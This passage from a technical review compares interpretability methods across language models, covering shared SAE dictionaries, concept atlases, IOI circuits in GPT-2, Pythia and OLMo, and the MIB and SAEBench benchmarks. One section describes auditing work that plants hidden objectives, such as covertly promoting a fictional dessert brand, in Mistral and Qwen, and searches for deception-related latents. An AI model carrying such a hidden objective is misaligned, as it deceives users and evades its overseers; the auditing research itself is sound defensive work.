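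None of these checks shows how much of the agreement comes from the models and how much from the text they all processed. Ognev and colleagues repeated their measurements on Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on, and got a median correlation of 0.72. They conclude that the agreement comes from the models and not from the training text. The result rules out dependence on one collection of documents, but all four models still processed the same Wikipedia articles. Replacing one of the models with a randomly initialized network, as Heap and colleagues did for ordinary SAEs, would show how much agreement the text produces by itself.

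The dictionary was also trained only on activations from small base models reading English text, taken at a single layer about 85% of the way through each model. Results from one small chat model are weak evidence about the large chat models in which deception would matter most. Three training runs with different seeds reconstructed the activations almost equally well, but this doesn't show that they learned the same latents, since ordinary SAEs can match in reconstruction and still learn different ones.

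Design choices can determine how different two models appear. The DFC reserves 10% of its latents for one model or the other. In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues found 24 latents, or 0.07%, that clearly responded in only one model. The two studies compared different models, but much of the gap must come from the dictionaries, so neither percentage measures how much the models differ.

### Attaching a new model to labelled concepts

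It takes less work to keep a dictionary that somebody has already labelled and connect new models to it. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B as the reference, or "concept atlas", and connected versions of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama to it. They ran the same texts through Gemma and each new model and kept each unit's highest activation in each text, which avoids the tokenizer problem but discards where in the text the unit responded. They then fitted a map restricted to rotations and reflections, which did better than the alternatives they tried.

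To find a concept, a researcher selects the relevant atlas latents, and the map ranks the new model's units by how closely they align with that selection. For example, Puri and colleagues queried for "secrets and deception" and found two relevant units in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They also used the query to steer the chat version towards text on that theme. This is close to what the outside researcher wants, and she wouldn't have to train an SAE. But, as with one-to-one matching, the query would return units even if the model had none for deception, so she would have to read the texts that activate them to check them.

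Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, train the atlas on several models at once. Their panel has four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a fifth joins through a decoder alone:

$$\hat{h}_\star = D_\star z_A.$$

The coefficients $z_A$ come from the four panel models reading the same text, and only the decoder $D_\star$ belongs to the new model. A deception latent firing therefore shows only that the panel responded to the text. Wu and Che require further evidence, such as a strong decoder direction or an effect from steering, before they attribute a latent to the new model.

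Ognev and colleagues tested their own versions of both methods by adding Gemma to a frozen SharedSAE. A linear map into another model explained 69% as much variance as Gemma's dedicated SAE, compared with 80% for a decoder alone and 98% for a trained encoder and decoder. These results favour training both parts, at least for reconstruction, which isn't the main purpose of Puri and colleagues' method.

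Wu and Che subtract the atlas's reconstruction from the new model's activations and train a second SAE on the remainder, so that anything the panel can't account for ends up there. To test this, they planted hidden objectives in Mistral and Qwen, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The top-ranked latent in the second SAE corresponded to the planted objective in all six runs. They also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on Mistral for comparison, and both failed.

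The remainder is harder to interpret when nobody has planted anything. The atlas left 73% of the variance in Qwen unexplained, and the second SAE contained a group of latents for justifying emergency powers and media restrictions. Even with Qwen in the panel, the atlas left 53% unexplained, partly because a few of Qwen's dimensions have very large values. A deception latent in Qwen's remainder could therefore be a feature the other models lack, or a common one that the atlas reconstructed badly.

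## Whether models solve the same task with the same circuit

Two models can represent the same concepts but use them differently. Comparing their circuits can show whether they do, because a circuit describes how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once, "Mary".

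### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this. They worked backwards from the output, patching the connections between heads to see which earlier heads the later ones relied on. They arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carries out three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
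2. S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise the logit of "Mary".

Induction heads also help mark the repeated name, although they are known for a different job. Backup name movers take over if the ordinary ones fail. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the ordinary name movers at once, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" fell by only 5%.

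"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone kept 87% of it.

Later studies often use a ratio that also takes account of how the model does with no circuit at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

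$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. The 87% equals this ratio only if the empty circuit's logit difference is zero. If it were 1, the score would be $(3.10-1)/(3.56-1)$, or 0.82. Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the "negative name movers" in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

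More than one circuit can get a high score. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But when they disabled some of the smaller circuit's heads in both it and the full model, the full model performed much better. The 26-head circuit did better on this test, though it also failed when they searched for the most damaging combinations of heads to disable.

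### Early evidence for shared circuits

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several kinds of heads through the training of Pythia models, with additional data from models of up to 12 billion parameters. Name movers and other specialized heads appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The algorithm for IOI often stayed the same even when the heads carrying it out changed. But like Trott's results, these cover only the Pythia family.

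Successor heads seemed to extend the pattern to other model families. These heads raise the logit of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" when they attend to "Monday". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) cites work by Rhys Gould and colleagues that found them in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models.

Finding the same type of head in two models doesn't show that both depend on it for the same task. Xu tested for this dependence directly.

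### Twelve comparisons with one procedure

Xu compared three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile text collection, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B were trained on DCLM. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Xu tested each model on four tasks, using words that are single tokens in all three tokenizers.

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
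| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any two-digit number above 32 |
| Successor | Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday | Saturday |
| Variable binding | Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in | Paris |

The procedure was the same each time:

1. Screen the heads by their attention. The name-mover screen, for instance, looks for heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the indirect object, and selects the top five. For previous-token and induction heads, Xu took every head above a fixed cutoff.
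2. Ablate the selected heads together, replacing their outputs with averages, and measure the change in accuracy. An answer counts as correct only if the right token has the highest logit of all.
3. Ablate the same number of random heads from the same layers as a control. For the main task-specific screens, Xu repeated this with ten random sets.

On IOI, the four screens gave very different results in the three models. The last four columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

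| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-Inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

Pythia loses almost all of its ability to do the task without its previous-token heads, a drop of 82 points, while the other two models do better without theirs. OLMo depends most on its S-Inhibition heads and OLMoE on its name movers. Controls support the OLMo and OLMoE results. Removing random heads lowers OLMo's performance by about 7 points, compared with 32 for the S-Inhibition heads, and OLMoE's by about half a point, compared with 18 for the name movers. Xu describes the Pythia effect as infinitely larger than the control but doesn't give figures for ten random sets.

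Across all four tasks, these were the heads whose removal did the most damage:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-Inhibition, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

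Xu concludes that no two of the 12 cells share the same main type of head with an effect of comparable size. This conclusion depends heavily on how close two effects must be to count as comparable. OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads for variable binding, and the effects differ by only six points, which a reader could reasonably count as agreement.

Some of the other cells are unreliable. All five of OLMo's task-specific heads for the successor task are in the first layer, where removing even five random heads lowers accuracy by 57 points on average. In Pythia, removing the top five heads for variable binding raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, so those heads were hurting performance. Most of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt. Xu then filtered out heads of that kind, and the −16 in the table comes from removing the top five that remained. The same filter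 didn't help in OLMo, where heads that attend mainly to the first token contribute to the task.

The successor results are also weak evidence against successor heads. Xu's screen looks for heads that attend to the current item, but doesn't test whether they advance the sequence. Pythia's top candidate gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one, so the screen may have picked the wrong head.

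### How much the three models really disagree

Accuracy overstates how much the three models differ on IOI. Removing OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. Heads of this type therefore matter in all three models, and they look irrelevant in OLMoE only because "Mary" still ranks highest.

OLMoE's low starting accuracy has a similar explanation. It gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of them some other word or punctuation mark has a higher logit than either name. Accuracy rises by 26 points without the previous-token heads, but this may be because the model produces names more often, not because it chooses between them better.

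Pythia is also more like GPT-2 small than the first table suggests. Removing its name movers alone did not hurt performance, but when Xu removed them together with the S-Inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points and Pythia began to favour the wrong name. So Pythia seems to have a late-layer route like the one in GPT-2 small, as well as its earlier route through previous-token heads.

The study has one author and covers three models, and Xu chose the screens by hand. They would miss a mechanism that runs through MLP blocks, or through heads with an attention pattern Xu didn't think to look for. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models in general build their circuits on previous-token heads, since OLMoE did so on three of four tasks. That is a guess from one such model, and on the greater-than task the previous-token heads beat the task-specific ones only narrowly, 6.0 points to 4.6.

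A bigger problem is that each model comes from a single training run. In an earlier paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu trained one small model from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. The same method picked out a different set of heads in each run. In one run they were four heads in the first layer, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from that layer did nothing. In the other five runs the selected heads were all in the last three layers. (The separation wasn't perfect. Removing the heads with the same four first-layer numbers from a second run halved its accuracy too.)

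The differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE could therefore come from architecture, data or seed, as with Wilam's two models. The small models show only that the positions of particular heads change from one seed to another. The comparison of 12 cells depends on whether the main type of head also changes, which Xu leaves open.

### Why GPT-2 small scored 57%

Xu chose models of this size partly because GPT-2 small seemed unable to do IOI. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, hardly better than guessing. But other studies report much higher scores for GPT-2 small, and the best-known IOI circuit comes from that model.

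| Study | Sentence templates | Correct name is the top answer | Correct name beats the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 | – | 99.3% |
| Mueller and colleagues | 43 | 92% | 100% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 4 | 79.7% | – |
| Xu | 1, with the names in either order | 13% | 57% |

The two right-hand columns measure different things, so the 57% should not be compared with the benchmark's 92%. In Mueller and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 71% on the first measure but 100% on the second. The first measure makes Llama look worse at IOI than GPT-2 small, although both models always preferred the right name. Xu's figures are far below the others on either measure, so the scoring method can't explain the gap.

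Wording can have a large effect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 small failed 93.3% of prompts in which the gift was "the keys" and 7.5% of the rest, so its accuracy without the keys would have been almost the same as in the benchmark. A plausible reason is that "gave the keys to" makes "the" a likely next word, as in "the keys to the house", which counts as a failure even if the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". But Xu's template is nearly identical to the example sentence Wang and colleagues used, and it rotates through six objects, so a single awkward one would affect only about a sixth of the prompts.

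The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists a "GPT-2 124M" with GPT-2's design and size but trained on FineWeb, a newer collection of web text. The later paper uses the same label without specifying which weights. If they are the same weights, the 57% is not evidence about OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

OpenAI's model can clearly do the task, and so can other models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, which scores 99% on the benchmark. Xu's comparison of the three larger models doesn't depend on this point, but the confusion shows that a design and a parameter count aren't enough to identify a model. A script for a shared access interface normally specifies the exact weights it loads, so publishing that line would have resolved the confusion.

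### One model, several circuits

Comparing two models' circuits is even harder if each model has more than one circuit for the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. The method starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer, finds the earlier components whose signals made each head attend where it did, and repeats the search for those components.

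In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups based on whether the indirect object came first or second in the pair of names. In Pythia 160M, they fell into smaller groups based on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". A team that compared the models on a single template would miss both patterns, and its result could depend on which template it chose.

Comparing only the heads can miss the difference. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the original name movers, does that job in both groups of prompts, but the signals that guide it differ. The main signal marks "Mary" as the second item in a pair when the name comes second, while the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the evidence that the signals differ doesn't depend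 on the descriptions, because the measured signals point in partly opposite directions.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) checked whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was as faithful on the new variant as the circuit found on that variant, allowing for noise.

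| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding is like variable binding, but with objects in boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object and only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's or the two may only partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms, and four of them are from IOI. Every pair transferred in sequence completion, the task researchers use to study induction heads.

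A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when it combines separate circuits for different tasks. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed addition with entity binding and looked for a single circuit in Llama. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the circuits found separately for each task. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the combined circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. Two teams could therefore publish different but faithful "IOI circuits" for the same model just because they used different mixtures of sentences.

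### Different connections, same mechanism

Different circuits sometimes implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They then used an automatic method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time when doing so hardly affects the output. With three samples per condition, this produced 75 circuits.

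Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band, found using different samples of words, had an overlap of only 0.385. If each had 1,000 connections, they would share about 556. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, which is nearly as high, so this result is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

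To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in every condition and added those that appeared for only one band. Specialized additions would have helped mainly on that band, but on average these helped on the other bands 81–97% as much. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The researchers also built small models that used two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

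Redundancy explains how this can happen. Suppose two connections carry the same information. Removing either one has little effect, but once it's gone, the other becomes essential. A small change in the sample can determine which one the algorithm removes first, so two runs can produce circuits that contain different connections but do the same thing.

These results come mostly from one simple copying task, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. They also don't rule out differences in the features inside a component, where Franco and colleagues found differences. Still, they suggest that low overlap between two lists of connections is very weak evidence of different mechanisms. The transfer tests that Rai and colleagues ran are better evidence because they measure what the circuits do. In their data, overlap was a poor guide to transfer, with a median overlap of 0.45 for pairs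 that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both.

How researchers run a circuit can also change the result. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any head in the circuit, not just those listed as part of the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit that scores nearly perfectly in one paper could score far lower under another paper's method.

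Whether two models solve a task the same way thus depends on the level at which a researcher describes them. They could use different connections but the same types of head, or different types of head but the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues' results do not account for Xu's, because Xu compared types of head and measured the effect of removing them. But all three models could still find the answer by ruling out the repeated name.

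We can check whether two models use the same algorithm by testing a prediction of that algorithm in each. We can't run Pythia's circuit inside OLMo, because the two models don't have the same heads or connections. Wang and colleagues tested such a prediction in GPT-2 small. They reasoned that if the model rules out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over his gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate stayed below 1%.

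Researchers could run the same prompts on Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE without access to their activations. If all three made the same mistake, that would be evidence of a shared strategy and would help predict how the models fail. Switching the behaviour off would still require finding the responsible heads in each model separately.

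## Benchmarks for interpretability methods across models

A benchmark tests every interpretability method on the same tasks and inputs and scores them the same way, which removes some of the reasons two teams can find different circuits in the same model. The results usually form a table with one row per method and one column per model. Readers can rank methods on one model by reading down a column, or compare models using one method by reading along a row. The second comparison is closer to what the outside researcher wants to do with the two developers' models.

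One method's scores across several models are harder to interpret than several methods' scores on the same model. If a method scores well on one model and badly on another, the second model may lack what the method is designed to detect, or the method may have failed to detect it. Researchers built the main benchmarks to rank methods, so they support comparisons between methods much better than comparisons between models.

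### What MIB keeps the same

MIB (Mueller et al., ICML 2025) has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the components and connections a model uses for a task. In the causal variable localization track, it has to find where an activation stores a given piece of information, such as a city's continent.

The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Not every model takes every task in the circuit track:

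| Task | What the model has to do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Complete a sentence with the right name | All four |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Give the letter of an answer that the prompt already contains | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Easy | Answer school science questions | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder ones | Llama |

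Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the benchmark focuses on model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic part of the circuit track for a different reason, which is that these models split numbers into digits. Llama can answer "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" with the single token "38", but Gemma and Qwen need "3" and then "8", so a score based on one token would measure only half of their answer. IOI is therefore the only task on which the circuit track covers all four models.

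Every prompt in MIB has a fixed counterfactual prompt, which supplies the activations for patching. This removes a major source of disagreement between patching experiments. MIB also has a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that are not in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should score poorly. Teams upload their circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on the private prompts.

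### Scoring circuits of several sizes

The circuit track uses the faithfulness ratio, which is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. Larger circuits usually find it easier to match the model, so MIB asks for nine circuits, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Choosing a whole attention head counts as choosing all its outgoing connections, which lets methods that select heads compete with methods that select connections. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

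$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size favour it exactly as strongly as the full model does. MIB estimates both areas from the sizes it tests. In this invented example, faithfulness is constant within each range of sizes:

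| Share of connections kept | Width | Faithfulness | Adds to CPR | Adds to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10–20% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 20–50% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 50–100% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.98 | 0.14 |

The CPR of 0.98 is misleadingly close to a perfect match because the medium-sized circuits overshoot by about as much as the small ones fall short. Both count as errors in CMD.

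Small circuits have very little influence on either score, even though they are the ones a person has the best chance of understanding. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with less than 2% of the connections and matched the model perfectly above that, its CMD would be 0.02, which is among the best scores on the leaderboard.

### An exact method that works on one model

The most direct way to score a connection is to patch that connection alone and see how much the output changes. This exact edge patching needs a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

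$$\mathrm{score}(u \to v) \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to the input to component $v$. The estimate assumes the model's response is linear, so it can be badly wrong when it isn't. EAP-IG-inputs, a version that uses integrated gradients, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts' embeddings.

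These are the CMD scores on IOI, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG-inputs found IOI circuits that match Qwen closely, so the 0.49 for exact edge patching reflects a failure of that method on Qwen. Read alone, the row for exact edge patching could suggest that GPT-2 has a neat circuit for IOI and Qwen doesn't. Redundancy is one possible cause of the failure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because exact patching did well on GPT-2 despite its backup heads.

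A low CMD shows that a model has circuits that reproduce its behaviour, but a high CMD may mean only that the method didn't find them. A researcher comparing two models should therefore run several methods on each and compare the best scores. If she can run only one, EAP-IG-inputs is a sensible choice. Its CMD is at most 0.14 on ten of the eleven model-task pairs and 0.22 on the other, Llama with ARC Challenge. The four low scores on IOI show that each model has a faithful circuit, but MIB doesn't test whether those circuits resemble each other.

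CPR is worse for comparing models. On IOI, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85 for GPT-2 and 3.20 for Gemma. Gemma's score may be higher because it has more components that work against the right answer, or because the full model's logit difference is small. Barez and colleagues warn that a denominator close to zero can push such ratios far outside the range from 0 to 1.

The two scores for GPT-2 also can't come from the same circuits, because a curve that averages 1.85 can't be within 0.03 of 1 on average. A paper that reports that a method "found the IOI circuit" in MIB should state which score the circuit was chosen for.

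### SAE latents against raw dimensions

The other track tests whether a method can change one piece of information in an activation. For example, the prompt might be "Paris is on the continent of" and the counterfactual prompt might be about Tokyo. The method converts the Paris activation into new coordinates, replaces the values of the coordinates it identifies as storing the continent with Tokyo's values, and converts the result back. If the model now answers "Asia", the method passes that test. The score is the percentage of tests in which the model gives the output expected after the swap.

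The coordinates can be SAE latents or the activation's raw dimensions. For both, MIB trains a mask that selects which coordinates to swap. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns its own directions from examples of successful swaps. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers.

| Information | Model | Raw dimensions | SAE latents | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | Gemma | 66 | 64 | 75 |
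| A city's continent | Llama | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| Whether a sum carries a one | Gemma | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| Whether a sum carries a one | Llama | 47 | 38 | 54 |
| Position of the right answer (MCQA) | Gemma | 63 | 51 | 77 |
| Position of the right answer (MCQA) | Llama | 66 | 58 | 77 |

In Arad and colleagues' results, SAE latents scored lower than raw dimensions in all 12 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. When each method was scored at its best layer instead of by its average across layers, SAE latents scored higher in three comparisons, by one point each.

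One reply is that the test favours supervised methods. DAS learns from the same kind of swap that the test uses, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge, while an SAE learns its latents without labels. This is a fair defence of SAEs when they are compared with DAS, but not when they are compared with raw dimensions, because nobody trained those to separate concepts either, and the mask was supervised for both SAE latents and raw dimensions.

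A better defence is that the mask can select as many coordinates as it needs, so the result doesn't show that one raw dimension is as informative as one latent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that it isn't, using classifiers trained on only a few units at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on latents from any of the SAEs clearly beat those trained on the same number of raw dimensions, which were about 65% accurate. SAEs thus seem to represent a concept with fewer units, which helps a person reading the units but not a method that can use hundreds at once.

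In this track, DAS scores almost the same on Gemma and Llama for all three city attributes, but it scores 31 on Gemma and 54 on Llama for the carried 1 in arithmetic. This gap could come from the tokenizer, because Gemma generates its answer digit by digit and so may handle the carry at a different point from Llama.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues report four teams and ten methods. Two of the teams shared eight members, and a third included two of the organizers, so the community behind the entries was smaller than those counts suggest.

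The published tables list five of the new circuit methods across eleven pairs of model and task, but 34 of the 55 cells are empty. The competition required only three pairs, IOI on GPT-2 and Qwen and multiple choice on Qwen, and these account for 15 of the 21 filled cells. A team led by Yaniv Nikankin supplied the other six. There is therefore almost no evidence about how the new methods compare on Gemma or Llama. Arad and colleagues say limits on memory, running time or access to hardware could explain the gaps.

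*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores that four methods gave to each connection. Three were versions of EAP, and the fourth was edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. On the three required pairs, the combination raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, meaning that its circuits favoured the right answer more strongly. Its average CMD was 0.03, the same as that of EAP-IG-inputs, so its circuits matched the full model no better.

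Nikankin's team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training prompts. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but it did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice with Llama (0.45 versus 0.14). A third team scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections, and got 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, much like exact edge patching. If the competition had used only GPT-2, all of these methods would have looked about equally good.

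Even the baseline scores are uncertain. For the three required pairs, Arad and colleagues report the same CPR and CMD for EAP-IG-inputs on the private test as Mondorf and colleagues report on the public test. Mondorf and colleagues give different private-test scores, which affects how large some improvements look. On multiple choice with Qwen, their combined method has a CMD of 0.04, which is half the baseline in one paper (0.08) and barely better than the baseline in the other (0.05). The private test for this task has only 50 prompts. Mondorf and colleagues also say they couldn't precisely reproduce the public baselines.

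In the causal variable track, one team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions. On Llama, its simpler method raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough function can find features the model doesn't have, because the function learns to compute them. A method can therefore score higher while giving weaker evidence about the model. Random networks could also serve as a check here, since a method that appears to find the continent in an untrained model must be computing it itself.

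The leaderboard remains open to new entries in both tracks.

### Whether SAE quality scores predict usefulness

SAEBench ranks ways of training SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 of them, using seven designs, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. They also scored some of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs. The benchmark has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
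| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a description when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
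| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier for profession from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing one concept's latents leaves related concepts alone |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city and not the others |

Developers had mostly judged SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. For most other designs, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and descriptions but worsened SCR and absorption.

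The results also depended on the model. Reconstruction followed similar trends in Gemma and Pythia, but the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear in Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

SCR may also be at fault. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures, having helped to create SAEBench himself. SCR and TPP failed several basic checks:

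- When he scored the same SAE five times with different seeds, the standard deviation of TPP with ten latents removed was 39% of its average.
- With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, as if training made it worse.
- On artificial data with known features, SCR with ten latents removed ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends against using either measure. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five measures, including these two, so the case for that design now depends mainly on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues say that the designs score nearly the same on sparse probing.

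Random variation limits the other measures too. Chanin estimates that two SAEs, each scored once, must differ by about 3.93 times a measure's standard deviation before the gap is reliable. For SCR with ten latents removed, that is $3.93 \times 0.008$, or about 0.03. He also trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, the kind of score SAEBench was meant to improve on.

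Some benchmarks test only an SAE's encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept firing on the same text but had another latent's decoder direction. Scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability hardly changed, because both use only the encoder, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a latent will be useful for steering.

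### Comparing SAEs for different models

Chanin's audit includes SAEs for three models, so the results in each row of the table can be compared across models. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent. The default version of sparse probing uses five datasets, and a newer version, sae-probes, uses 113.

| SAE | Default, 5 datasets | sae-probes, 113 datasets |
|---|---|---|
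| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.742 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.690 |

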